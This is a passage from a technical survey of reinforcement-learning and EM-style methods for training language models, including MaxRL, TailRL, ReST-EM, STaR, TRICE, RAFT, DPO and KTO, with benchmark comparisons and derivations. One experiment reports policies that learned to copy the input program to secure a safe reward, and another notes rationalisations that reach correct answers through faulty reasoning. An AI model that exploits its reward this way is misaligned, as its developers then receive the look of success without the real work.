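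Most users have no perfect checker, so majority voting is a useful second measure. Here the program draws thousands of answers and returns the most common one. With the 4-billion-parameter model, MaxRL scored 14.0% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, against 7.0% for GRPO. The differences on the other test sets were small. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the scores were 26.7% against 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

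Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether MaxRL had taught the 4-billion-parameter model to solve new problems. With 4,096 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the MaxRL model solved 27 at least once, while the GRPO model and the original model each solved 23. Three of the 27 were problems that neither of the other models solved. But the MaxRL model answered those three correctly in only 15 of 12,288 attempts, or about one in 800. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would be right nearly as often, about once in 1,000 attempts. The other models failed in just as many attempts, which suggests that something did change, but these results fall well short of showing a dependable new skill.

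All of these comparisons come from the group that developed MaxRL, and they cover models of up to 4 billion parameters. The main theory assumes right-or-wrong rewards, and all the training was on-policy, meaning each batch of samples was used for only one update. Tajwar and colleagues list both as limits. The on-policy restriction matters to anyone who hopes to keep EM's main practical advantage, which is taking many gradient steps on one batch.

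### What pass@k measures

Researchers often use pass@k at large k as evidence of how varied a model's answers are. Tajwar and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning lowered pass@k below the original model's, and others, including one on a method called ProRL, in which pass@k rose. Their own results suggest that the choice of objective accounts for part of the drop in pass@k.

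Pass@k depends only on each prompt's pass rate. A policy that gives the same correct proof half the time has the same pass@k as one that is correct half the time but uses a hundred different proofs. A high average pass@k means that the policy has some chance of success on many problems, but it doesn't show that the policy can solve any one of them in several ways.

For one prompt, the gradient of log p points in the same direction as the gradient of p, so MaxRL also gives no extra credit for a second kind of correct answer. Any variety it preserves among answers to the same prompt must come from the path training takes.

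### From right-or-wrong to graded rewards

Many tasks have graded rewards, such as how much faster a program runs. The simplest extension of MaxRL to these tasks replaces log p with the logarithm of the prompt's expected reward, which doesn't change how policies rank on any single prompt. Tajwar and colleagues tried this extension in a maze task where shorter paths earned more reward, and it outperformed GRPO.

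*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change with its method, TailRL, which treats every reward level between 0 and 1 as a separate pass mark. Expected reward is the probability of exceeding a pass mark, averaged over all pass marks. TailRL instead maximises the average of the logarithm of that probability. When rewards are only 0 or 1, every pass mark defines the same event, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL. With graded rewards, the series in pass@k becomes a series in *best-of-k*, the expected reward of the best of k samples.

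At each pass mark, the estimator divides one unit of credit equally among the samples that exceed the mark. Suppose three samples have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The credit is split among all three for marks up to 0.2 and between the top two from 0.2 to 0.5, and it all goes to the best sample from 0.5 to 0.9. The resulting weights are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, compared with 0.07, 0.17 and 0.30 under REINFORCE.

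TailRL's objective can rank policies differently from expected reward, even on a single prompt. A steady policy that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.5 otherwise has a higher expected reward than a risky policy that earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise (0.55 against 0.40). The risky policy scores higher on TailRL's objective (−0.92 against −1.15) because it reaches the high pass marks more often. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also prove that giving some pass marks more weight than others is equivalent to stretching the reward scale at those points, so the trainer's choice of scale becomes part of the objective.

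One TailRL experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite slow C++ programs so that they ran faster. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speed-up factor for a correct one, so copying the input reliably gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL produced more wrong programs but reached an average reward of 2.92 during training. On test problems, the best of its 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO.

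As in the maze, the methods that train for expected reward ended with lower expected reward, because they settled on a safe solution before they learned from the rare good ones. A second maze experiment varied how often the starting policy found a shortest path, from about 1% of attempts to 0.01%. Training for expected reward did not make reliable progress at the low end of this range, but the methods performed similarly once early successes were more common.

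Another test trained models to click on the right part of a screen. TailRL and RLOO had similar success rates with one attempt. But TailRL matched RLOO's 1,024-attempt success rate with only 8 attempts for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 7-billion-parameter one. TailRL and MaxRL share several authors, so these results aren't an independent test of the idea.

### The case for expected reward

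For a user who asks a question once and acts on the answer, the chance of getting a correct answer is pass@1. If each prompt is as common in training as in use, expected reward is the fraction of such users who get a correct answer. Method 1 gives 50 users in 100 a correct answer and Method 2 gives 45. Method 2's better pass@2 doesn't help these users, because they ask only once. If some prompts matter more than others, a developer can weight them by importance. The weight 1/p instead depends on how likely the current policy is to answer each prompt correctly.

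The balance changes if answers can be checked before anyone uses them. When the task is to write a program that has a good set of tests, or a proof in a formal language, the model can use more computing time to make many attempts. Pass@k then measures how often the user receives a correct answer, so an objective that preserves some chance of solving hard prompts benefits the user directly.

Some prompts with near-zero pass rates are hard, but others may have a wrong answer in the answer key, so that a good policy is rewarded only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose a policy matches a wrong key 1% of the time, and one adjustable score controls the probability p of the key's answer, so that ∇p is p(1 − p). Under REINFORCE, this prompt's gradient is 4% as large as that of a sound prompt with a pass rate of 0.5. The figure is 20% under GRPO, 29% under MaxRL of order 16, 143% under MaxRL of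 order 128, and nearly 200% under the full likelihood. Extra samples bring MaxRL closer to its intended objective but also make it more sensitive to wrong keys. A developer can limit the damage by auditing the prompts that the policy almost never gets right, or by capping their weight, which using a small number of samples does automatically.

Training with the logarithm can still be an option when the aim is expected reward. Davis and Recht compare the choice of h with the choice of loss function for a classifier, where the best option varies from task to task. People who want an accurate classifier routinely train it on the log-likelihood, because the number of correct answers gives a poor training signal, and then choose between classifiers by accuracy. The maze results suggest that policies can likewise be trained on the logarithm and chosen by expected reward. If so, pass@1 on new prompts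 with carefully checked answers is the measure to use for deciding when to stop training and whether the logarithm helped.

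## Training language models on their own successful answers

When a program can mark a language model's answers right or wrong, EM is easy to run. Each round samples many answers to each prompt from the current policy, keeps the correct ones, and fine-tunes the policy on them as if people had written them. Sampling and filtering form the E-step, because the remaining answers are draws from the target distribution, and fine-tuning is the M-step. A single round is usually called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The method needs no value network or reinforcement-learning software.

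### ReST-EM

The best-documented early test of this recipe at scale is ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied to Google's PaLM 2 models. Building on Dayan and Hinton, they make the probability of success proportional to some non-decreasing function of the reward and maximise EM's usual lower bound on its logarithm. If the function leaves the reward unchanged, the M-step maximises

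E[ r(x, y) log π(y|x; θ) ],

where the average runs over prompts and over answers from the previous round's policy. Singh and colleagues drew one large batch per round because constant resampling becomes very expensive for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

Singh and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from APPS. In each round, they sampled 32 answers per mathematics problem and 64 per programming task. They kept at most 10 correct answers per problem to stop easy problems from dominating the training set. For mathematics problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the cap cuts the ratio of kept answers from nine to one to about three to one. It also moves the objective partway from expected reward towards the average logarithm of the pass rate.

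Each M-step starts again from the original pretrained model instead of continuing from the last round's policy. The starting point wouldn't matter if the M-step found the exact best fit, but training stops when the reward on a validation set stops improving. A restarted policy may therefore match the new target less well than the previous policy did, so restarting gives up EM's guarantee to keep the policy close to the original model. In a test with a coding version of PaLM 2, restarting and continuing gave similar results on APPS, but restarting transferred much better to HumanEval, a different set of programming tasks.

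On MATH, the method raised test accuracy by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and by 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points for the coding model and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues also found that training on the policy's own answers gave better results than training on human-written solutions, using about 5,000 mathematics problems and one solution per problem in both cases. They suggest that the policy's own answers are closer to what the model would already write. That can't be the whole explanation, since PaLM 2-S improved even more when trained on PaLM 2-L's answers, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

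Later rounds had mixed effects. PaLM 2-L reached 41% on MATH after the second round and 41.9% after the third. When Singh and colleagues instead drew three times as many answers from the original model and trained once, it reached 40.3%. Even with right-or-wrong labels, a second round can help, because a real network falls short of its target and its next batch can contain correct answers to problems it previously failed. The differences in score are small, however. In another experiment, 4,000 training problems gave a slightly worse result than 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attributed to chance variation that they lacked the resources to measure.

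On APPS, the second round lowered test scores on both APPS and HumanEval, while training scores kept rising. EM's guarantee applies only to the training prompts, so test scores can still fall. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L also had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k tested, though the gap was usually largest at k = 1. With a majority vote over 64 answers, it scored 48.82% on MATH, compared with 44.02% for the original. A few rounds of filtering, with a cap and restarts, therefore did not cause the drop in pass@k that often follows GRPO training.

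### When the reasoning is the hidden variable

In ReST-EM the whole response is hidden and success is the observed event. One can also treat the known final answer a as the observed data and only the chain of reasoning z as hidden. The likelihood of the answer is then

p(a|x) = Σ π(z|x) p(a|z, x), summed over all chains of reasoning z.

If the reasoning always ends in a clear statement of the answer, p(a|z, x) is 1 or 0, and the sum is the pass rate. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but the second suggests a new way to sample, in which the program shows the model the answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads to it.

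In *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on its own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. For problems it gets wrong, the model is given the correct answer as a hint and writes a justification for it, which is called *rationalisation*. Fine-tuning uses both kinds of reasoning. The starting model must already do better than chance, and the method failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. Questions with only two possible answers are also a problem, because a guess is right half the time and poor reasoning therefore enters the training set. Singh and colleagues left rationalisation out of ReST-EM after preliminary trials in which it produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

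A hint can also fail to produce any usable reasoning, and the problem then drops out of that round. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes STaR as a biased form of EM that gives too little weight to difficult problems. The paper's own method, TRICE, maximises the average log-probability of the correct answer, which is the per-prompt objective. The gradient of this objective for one problem is the average of ∇log π(z|x) over reasoning that leads to the right answer.

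TRICE estimates this average with a memory that holds one chain of reasoning per problem, initially one that the model wrote after seeing the answer. Whenever a problem comes up in training, the policy writes a new chain without seeing the answer, and this replaces the stored chain if it reaches the right answer. TRICE then trains on the stored chain if it is correct. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 gets a new chain only about once in ten visits, but it contributes to training on every visit once the memory holds a correct chain. With plain filtering and one sample per visit, it would contribute on only about one visit in ten. However, a stored chain may come from a much older policy, which biases the gradient. Phan and colleagues expect this bias to shrink as accuracy rises and the learning rate falls.

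TRICE also uses incorrect chains of reasoning to reduce gradient noise. It subtracts β ∇log π(z̃|x) from each gradient, where z̃ is the newly sampled chain and β is roughly the share of new chains that are correct. The subtracted term averages to zero for the same reason that the baseline term in REINFORCE does.

- If the new chain is correct, it receives a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- If the new chain is wrong, the remembered correct chain receives a weight of 1 and the wrong one receives −0.8, which makes it less likely.

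Early in training β is small, so wrong chains have little effect. As the policy approaches perfect accuracy, β approaches 1, the frequent correct chains have almost no effect, and the noise in the gradient disappears. The correction leaves the average gradient unchanged, so TRICE learns from failures without changing what it maximises, unlike methods that build rejected answers into the objective. On GSM8K, TRICE outperformed STaR and even fine-tuning on reasoning written by people.

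Filtering on the known answer works only when a correct response must match that answer. A policy will almost never reproduce an expert's poem word for word, so a filter would reject almost everything. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) judged the sum over chains of reasoning impractical to compute in this case. They instead trained a critic to distinguish expert answers from the policy's, and rewarded the policy when the critic mistook its answer for an expert's. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against expert poems by 19.1 points over the baselines, which included fine-tuning on rationalised expert answers. They trained the policy with a version of GRPO, so the result favours a learned reward and a policy gradient over EM where no program can check the answer.

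### Filtered fine-tuning against policy gradients

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy needs its wrong answers by comparing methods that discard them with methods that use them. Each method trained the same two models on mathematics problems from a set of about 860,000. Xiong and colleagues tuned the batch sizes and learning rate separately for each method. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent over three test sets, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

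| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Reward of −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Reward of −1, learned baseline | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Compared with the prompt's average | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT is rejection-sampling fine-tuning in short rounds. In each round, it samples four answers to each of 1,024 prompts and fine-tunes the current policy on the correct ones for a few steps. It roughly matches PPO (proximal policy optimisation) on the Qwen model and scores one point lower on LLaMA. RAFT++ corrects for changes in the policy within a round by weighting updates by the ratio of new to old probability, and it limits the ratio's effect. It scores 0.2 points below GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 points below on LLaMA.

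These small gaps are not very surprising, because the methods are closely related. The first gradient step of an M-step is a policy-gradient step, and RAFT takes only a few steps before it draws new samples. RAFT++ also replaces the logarithm with the probability ratio, which makes it a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0. The REINFORCE runs used rewards of 1 and −1, which is the same as subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from RAFT++'s rewards and doubling the result. RAFT++ and REINFORCE therefore have the same average gradient direction at the start of a round, so the 3.4-point gap between them on LLaMA must come from noise and from the later steps in each round, not from a different goal. This experiment is good evidence that training on successes alone can work well, but it provides little evidence about long M-steps like those in ReST-EM.

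Discarding failures did hurt performance later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 rounds and then fell behind. Its entropy had dropped much more quickly, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the policy had stopped sampling different lines of reasoning. A likely cause is how RAFT++ treats prompts that the policy already solves. If all four sampled answers are correct, RAFT++ still makes those four more probable at the expense of other correct answers, while GRPO gives each a weight of zero. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the upper limit on the probability ratio, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later rounds.

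Wrong answers were not always useful either. Removing prompts with no correct answer gave REINFORCE its largest improvement in reward on LLaMA, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to its ignoring such prompts. This explanation does not fit well with their finding that subtracting each prompt's average reward did not improve the reward, since that also gives zero weight to prompts where every answer is wrong. A version of REINFORCE that skips prompts with all-correct or all-wrong answers scored 56.4 and 28.5, about the same as GRPO.

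How much discarding failures hurts a policy also depends on how long it trains on each batch. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing negative examples keeps the objective from growing without limit, which protects a policy from collapsing when it trains on old samples. But it also holds the policy near the distribution that produced the samples, which limits progress before the next batch. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, reports that training a model on its own successful answers also often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

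### A bound that loosens during training

The limit on progress follows from a bound that Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply to fine-tuning on filtered data. They write expected reward as an average over the reference policy's samples:

J = Σ π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] · r(x, y).

Any positive number u is at least 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio in brackets gives

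J ≥ Σ π_ref(y|x) r(x, y) log π(y|x) + a constant.

If rewards are 1 or 0, the sum includes only correct answers, so maximising it is ordinary fine-tuning on those answers. The two sides are equal when the policy matches the reference policy, and the gap grows as the policy moves away from it.

In the running example, the bound and the expected reward both start at 0.43. After one exact M-step, the bound is 0.51 and the expected reward is 0.60. For a policy that always gives C, the expected reward is 0.9 but the bound is minus infinity, because A and B sometimes succeed and this policy assigns them zero probability. Fine-tuning on the first batch will never produce that policy, however long it continues.

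Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each example's weight by q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where q is a recent copy of the policy. When q equals the current policy, the bound touches the expected reward again. A new E-step achieves this by drawing new samples, while their method reweights the old ones. In their example, a policy chooses between a left lever that succeeds half the time and a right lever that always succeeds. A reference policy that pulls each equally often succeeds 75% of the time. Fine-tuning on its successes gives a policy that pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time. With importance weights, training continues until the policy always pulls the right lever. Although the filtered data contain no failures, one can infer the left lever's lower success rate if the reference probabilities are known, because that lever accounts for half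 the attempts but only a third of the successes.

This benefit depends on success being partly random. If a checker always gives the same answer the same mark, an exact fit leaves all correct answers to a prompt with equal importance weights, so the weights have no effect within that prompt. They can still change the result when a network fits some examples better than others.

Qin and Springenberg's language-model experiment is harder to interpret than the lever example. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected chains of reasoning. The data and most of the settings were the same as for s1.1, an earlier model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Importance weighting raised the score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 66.7% and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 60.6% to 64.1%. On the easier MATH500 it made almost no difference (94.8% against 94.4%).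 AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is three more correct answers. Xiong and colleagues left that test out of their comparison because its results were so noisy.

The reasoning also came from a different model, whose probabilities Qin and Springenberg did not have. They used the starting model as the reference policy instead, so the weights are not those the theory requires. They also limited the weights to keep them from becoming extreme. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses the same problem by tying the weighting to the base model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used Qin and Springenberg's method as a baseline, which trained in much the same way as the paper's own method but ended with worse results.

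Their control experiments show more clearly when a filter loses useful information. They trained simulated walking and running robots on only the best 10% of recorded attempts, and compared the results with published scores for four reinforcement-learning algorithms that can learn from the full recordings. On recordings from expert policies, the weighted method did about as well as the best of the four, or better. On recordings of mixed quality, it scored lower than the best of them on all three robots (40.9 against 45.5, 85.0 against 95.0, and 75.8 against 81.8). Those algorithms also learn to predict the value of actions, so the gap can't be attributed to the discarded attempts alone.

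### Better targets from written feedback

Filtering leaves nothing to train on when every sampled answer is wrong. One remedy is to train the E-step itself. *BRiTE* (2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a form of EM that samples the hidden reasoning by trial and error, and instead uses reinforcement learning to generate better reasoning. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. Its method, VPD, uses one network as both a *student*, which receives only the prompt, and a *teacher*, which also receives feedback on the student's answer.

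VPD's E-step trains the teacher to approximate the exponential target, with the student as the reference policy. A classification loss raises the teacher's probability for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones, relative to the student's. The M-step then samples answers from the student and moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. It minimises KL(π ‖ q), the reverse of the standard direction, so VPD is closer to a policy-gradient method than its description as EM suggests. VPD also uses wrong answers, not just correct ones.

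Li and colleagues compared VPD with GRPO and with SDPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of teacher but does not train it. The scores are percentages on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and science questions from SciKnowEval.

| Task and model | Starting model | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.3 |
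| Science, Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Science, OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 27.7 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

In the programming test, VPD and SDPO received error messages that GRPO did not, so only the comparison between VPD and SDPO isolates the benefit of training the teacher. The science test is fairer to GRPO, because the feedback was a correct answer that the student had produced to the same question. VPD still scored higher, but its lead depended on how often the teacher was updated. The best setting was one E-step for every five M-steps, which gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model a score of 74.3. The model scored 70.2 with one E-step per M-step and 69.3 with one per ten, close to GRPO's 69.8. The E-steps also made training 30% to 55% slower than with SDPO.

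To cover questions that the student never answered correctly, Li and colleagues had the model itself critique failed attempts. Using this feedback, VPD scored 78.1% on the science questions with Qwen3-8B, against 74.9% for SDPO.

GRPO did best on mathematics, reaching 83.8% on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B, while SDPO's training collapsed and VPD's collapsed later. The same happened with a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues suspect that such a model cannot use the feedback properly, and that in mathematics an imprecise critique can lead the student towards faulty steps, whereas GRPO rewards any attempt that reaches the right answer.

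## Treating human preferences as a probability of success

When no program can check an answer, people have to judge whether it succeeded. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) defines the success event S as "this response is preferred" and uses EM to make that event more probable. Its algorithm, PMPO, also learns from rejected responses. The E-step needs a success probability p(S|y,x) for every sampled response, and the paper calls the definition of this probability a design choice that depends on the available information.

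### From a judgement to a number

The simplest form of human feedback is a rater accepting or rejecting each response. Training then works as it does when a program marks responses right or wrong. It takes many labels to show how good a response is. If half of all raters would accept a response, about half of its copies enter the training set, so its average weight is right. This assumes that strict and lenient raters are spread evenly over the responses.

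If a reward model scores the responses, the program can set p(S|y,x) proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the reward and T is a temperature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a rater prefers the first response to the second, so at a temperature of 1 the ratio of the two responses' weights equals these odds. A response whose reward is higher by 1, which raters prefer 73% of the time, gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. At a temperature of 0.1 it gets about 22,000 times the weight, which matches the odds that ten independent raters would prefer it if only unanimous verdicts counted.

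Exponentiated scores keep the size of the differences between responses, but using them assumes that one number per response can represent people's preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that real preference data often contain cycles. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score.

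With a threshold, there is no need to choose a temperature. The program labels a response as preferred if its score reaches some level, such as the average for that prompt, or if it ranks high among the samples. In their language-model experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues drew four responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and labelled the top two as preferred. This ranking rule only requires the scores to be in the right order. It ignores how far apart the scores are and whether any of the responses is good, so if all four are bad, two still count as successes.

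A label that depends on the other samples also changes its meaning as the policy improves. The table below shows the chance that a sampled response ranks in the top two of four if C always ranks above B, B always ranks above A, and the program breaks ties at random. The second row uses the policy obtained after three exact rounds of EM with the original success probabilities.

| Policy (A, B, C) | A in top two | B in top two | C in top two |
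|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.02, 0.20, 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

B is the same response in both rows. At first it usually counts as a success, because it is compared mainly with A. Later it is compared with C and almost never succeeds. Even C fails more often in the second row, because it is compared with copies of itself.

EM's guarantee assumes that the success probabilities stay fixed during an update. With top-two labels, it therefore holds only within a round, and it applies to the chance of beating samples from the old policy. In the example, one exact update raises that chance from 0.50 to 0.71. The next round uses new samples for comparison, which returns the success rate to 0.50 by construction, so the rate can't show whether the policy is improving.

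On the other hand, relative labels keep separating responses that are almost equally good. The earlier pair, with success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, took about 412 rounds to separate. With top-two labels and a ranking that is always right, three rounds are enough. If the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, training comes to favour the worse one just as quickly.

### Learning control from comparisons

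Researchers in robot control had combined preferences with EM-style updates some years earlier. The algorithm in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) learns from comparisons between whole trajectories to avoid the need for a hand-tuned reward function. It repeats four steps.

1. It fits a utility function, which scores states, so that the preferred trajectory in each recorded pair gets the higher total.
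2. It estimates action values from these utilities and improves the policy.
3. It runs the new policy to collect ten more trajectories.
4. It asks for a comparison between a promising new trajectory and the best one so far.

The second step works much like a round of MPO. Its E-step weights sampled actions exponentially, and its M-step fits the policy to the weighted actions. Wirth and colleagues, however, describe the second step as a form of relative entropy policy search.

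On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, the median return after 15 rounds was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier method by two of the same researchers. The algorithm requested only about one comparison per round. However, a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so they contained none of the errors and disagreements of human raters. The success signal also changed during training, because the algorithm refitted the utility function as new comparisons came in.

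### The target behind KL-penalised training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks quite different from EM, because it uses a policy gradient to maximise the expected score minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). But the identity that gave the exponential target its second derivation applies here too, with the policy in place of q and β in place of the temperature:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*),

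where π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

The best policy is therefore π\*, which is exactly the target that an E-step with temperature β would compute.

With β = 0.2, the reference policy in the running example has a penalised reward of 0.430. A policy that always gives C has a reward of 0.9, and subtracting its penalty of 0.322 leaves 0.578. The target has the highest penalised reward, 0.627, even though it still gives A 6% of the time and B 16%. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form of the best policy to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and finds that it was largely rediscovered in the literature on fine-tuning language models.

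The two procedures share a target but can end at different policies over a whole training run. Standard training from human feedback keeps the reference policy fixed and, if it succeeds, ends at π\*. Repeated EM replaces the reference policy after every round, which has the same effect as lowering β, so the policy keeps moving towards always giving C. One exact round of EM with a fixed reference policy therefore maximises the penalised reward, while many rounds that update the reference policy approach the maximum expected reward.

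### Is it Bayesian inference?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used this identity to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a KL penalty, if one text has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward produces only that text. They call this *distribution collapse* and regard it as a fault in the objective itself, one that would remain even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

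On their account, the KL penalty replaces this problem with a Bayesian one. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. The penalised reward, divided by β, is the lower bound F from the EM proof, with the policy as q. The policy gradient therefore performs an approximate E-step with a neural network, and there is no separate M-step.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit in separating the choice of target from the later choice of how to approximate it. For a chatbot that must never swear, the target could be the original model restricted to texts without swear words. The developer can fine-tune a model towards that target, or leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable samples. Bad behaviour can come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation, and the remedies differ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the same equivalence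 to imitate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

They also argue that training from human feedback succeeds because it keeps the model close to a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate. Generative distributional control, which fits a target distribution without maximising reward, works about as well as KL-penalised training.

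The identity is exact, but the conclusions drawn from it are less well supported. Nobody observes the "evidence" exp(r/β), and the developer sets its strength by choosing β. Depending on that choice, the same comparisons can count as one rater's opinion or as the unanimous verdict of ten. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on such settings. A policy also need not collapse onto one text when many outputs share the highest reward, as correct proofs do, because it can spread its probability over all of them and still be optimal.

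The penalty may also matter little in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result but reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. If so, the penalty cannot be the main reason trained models stay fluent. Stopping training early also need not produce a policy close to the posterior.

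### Three routes to the same target

The penalised policy gradient samples from the current policy and minimises KL(π ‖ π\*). EM samples from the reference policy, weights each response by exp(r/β) and minimises KL(π\* ‖ π). Both have the same optimum if the policy can match the target π\*, but otherwise the results can differ, as they did for the cart that had to steer round a post.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from the comparisons and needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for π\* for the reward:

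r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z.

They then treated the policy in training as if it were π\*. Every policy implies a reward in this way. The term β log Z would be impractical to compute, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The term therefore cancels, and the predicted probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ is

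σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

DPO trains the policy to maximise the log-probability of the raters' choices. Reward models are usually fitted the same way, except that in DPO the scores come from the policy's own probabilities.

Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so raters prefer C to A 67% of the time. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy and both implied rewards are zero, so the predicted chance that raters prefer C is 50%. At the target for β = 0.2, C's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.782 and A's has fallen from 0.5 to 0.059. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability differ by 3.5, and multiplying by β gives 0.7, the correct difference in scores.

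Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The update is larger when the implied rewards rank the two responses in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as effective as training a reward model and then using PPO, on tasks including summarisation and dialogue.

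DPO reaches the target only if the comparisons reflect the raters' true probabilities. If every recorded comparison between A and C favours C, DPO's loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that, in a related method, the implied reward changes with the policy, so training does not maximise any fixed reward. Any policy is optimal for the reward it implies, and only the data can show whether that reward matches people's preferences.

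Opinions differ on how DPO behaves when the policy can't match the target. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) argues that DPO minimises KL(π\* ‖ π), the same divergence as EM, and therefore spreads probability between the target's peaks. With a limited dataset, however, DPO's loss measures errors only on the recorded pairs. A policy that can't match the target will then fit best on the responses people compared, and it may differ from the policy EM would find.

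The methods can also take different paths to the same optimum. At β = 0.2, the target gives B a lower probability than the reference policy does, and EM lowers B's score from the first gradient step. The penalised policy gradient first raises B's score, as an unpenalised one would, because the penalty has no gradient while the policy equals the reference. DPO also raises it at first if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Its first step is then a policy-gradient step that uses each response's win rate against the reference policy as the reward, and B's win rate is 0.52. Both methods must later lower B's score, so stopping early can give different policies.

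### Learning from unpaired labels

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but much everyday feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method for such labels. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let u be log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the amount by which training has changed a response's log-probability. KTO gives the response a value of

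σ(β(u − z)) if it is desirable, and σ(β(z − u)) if it is undesirable,

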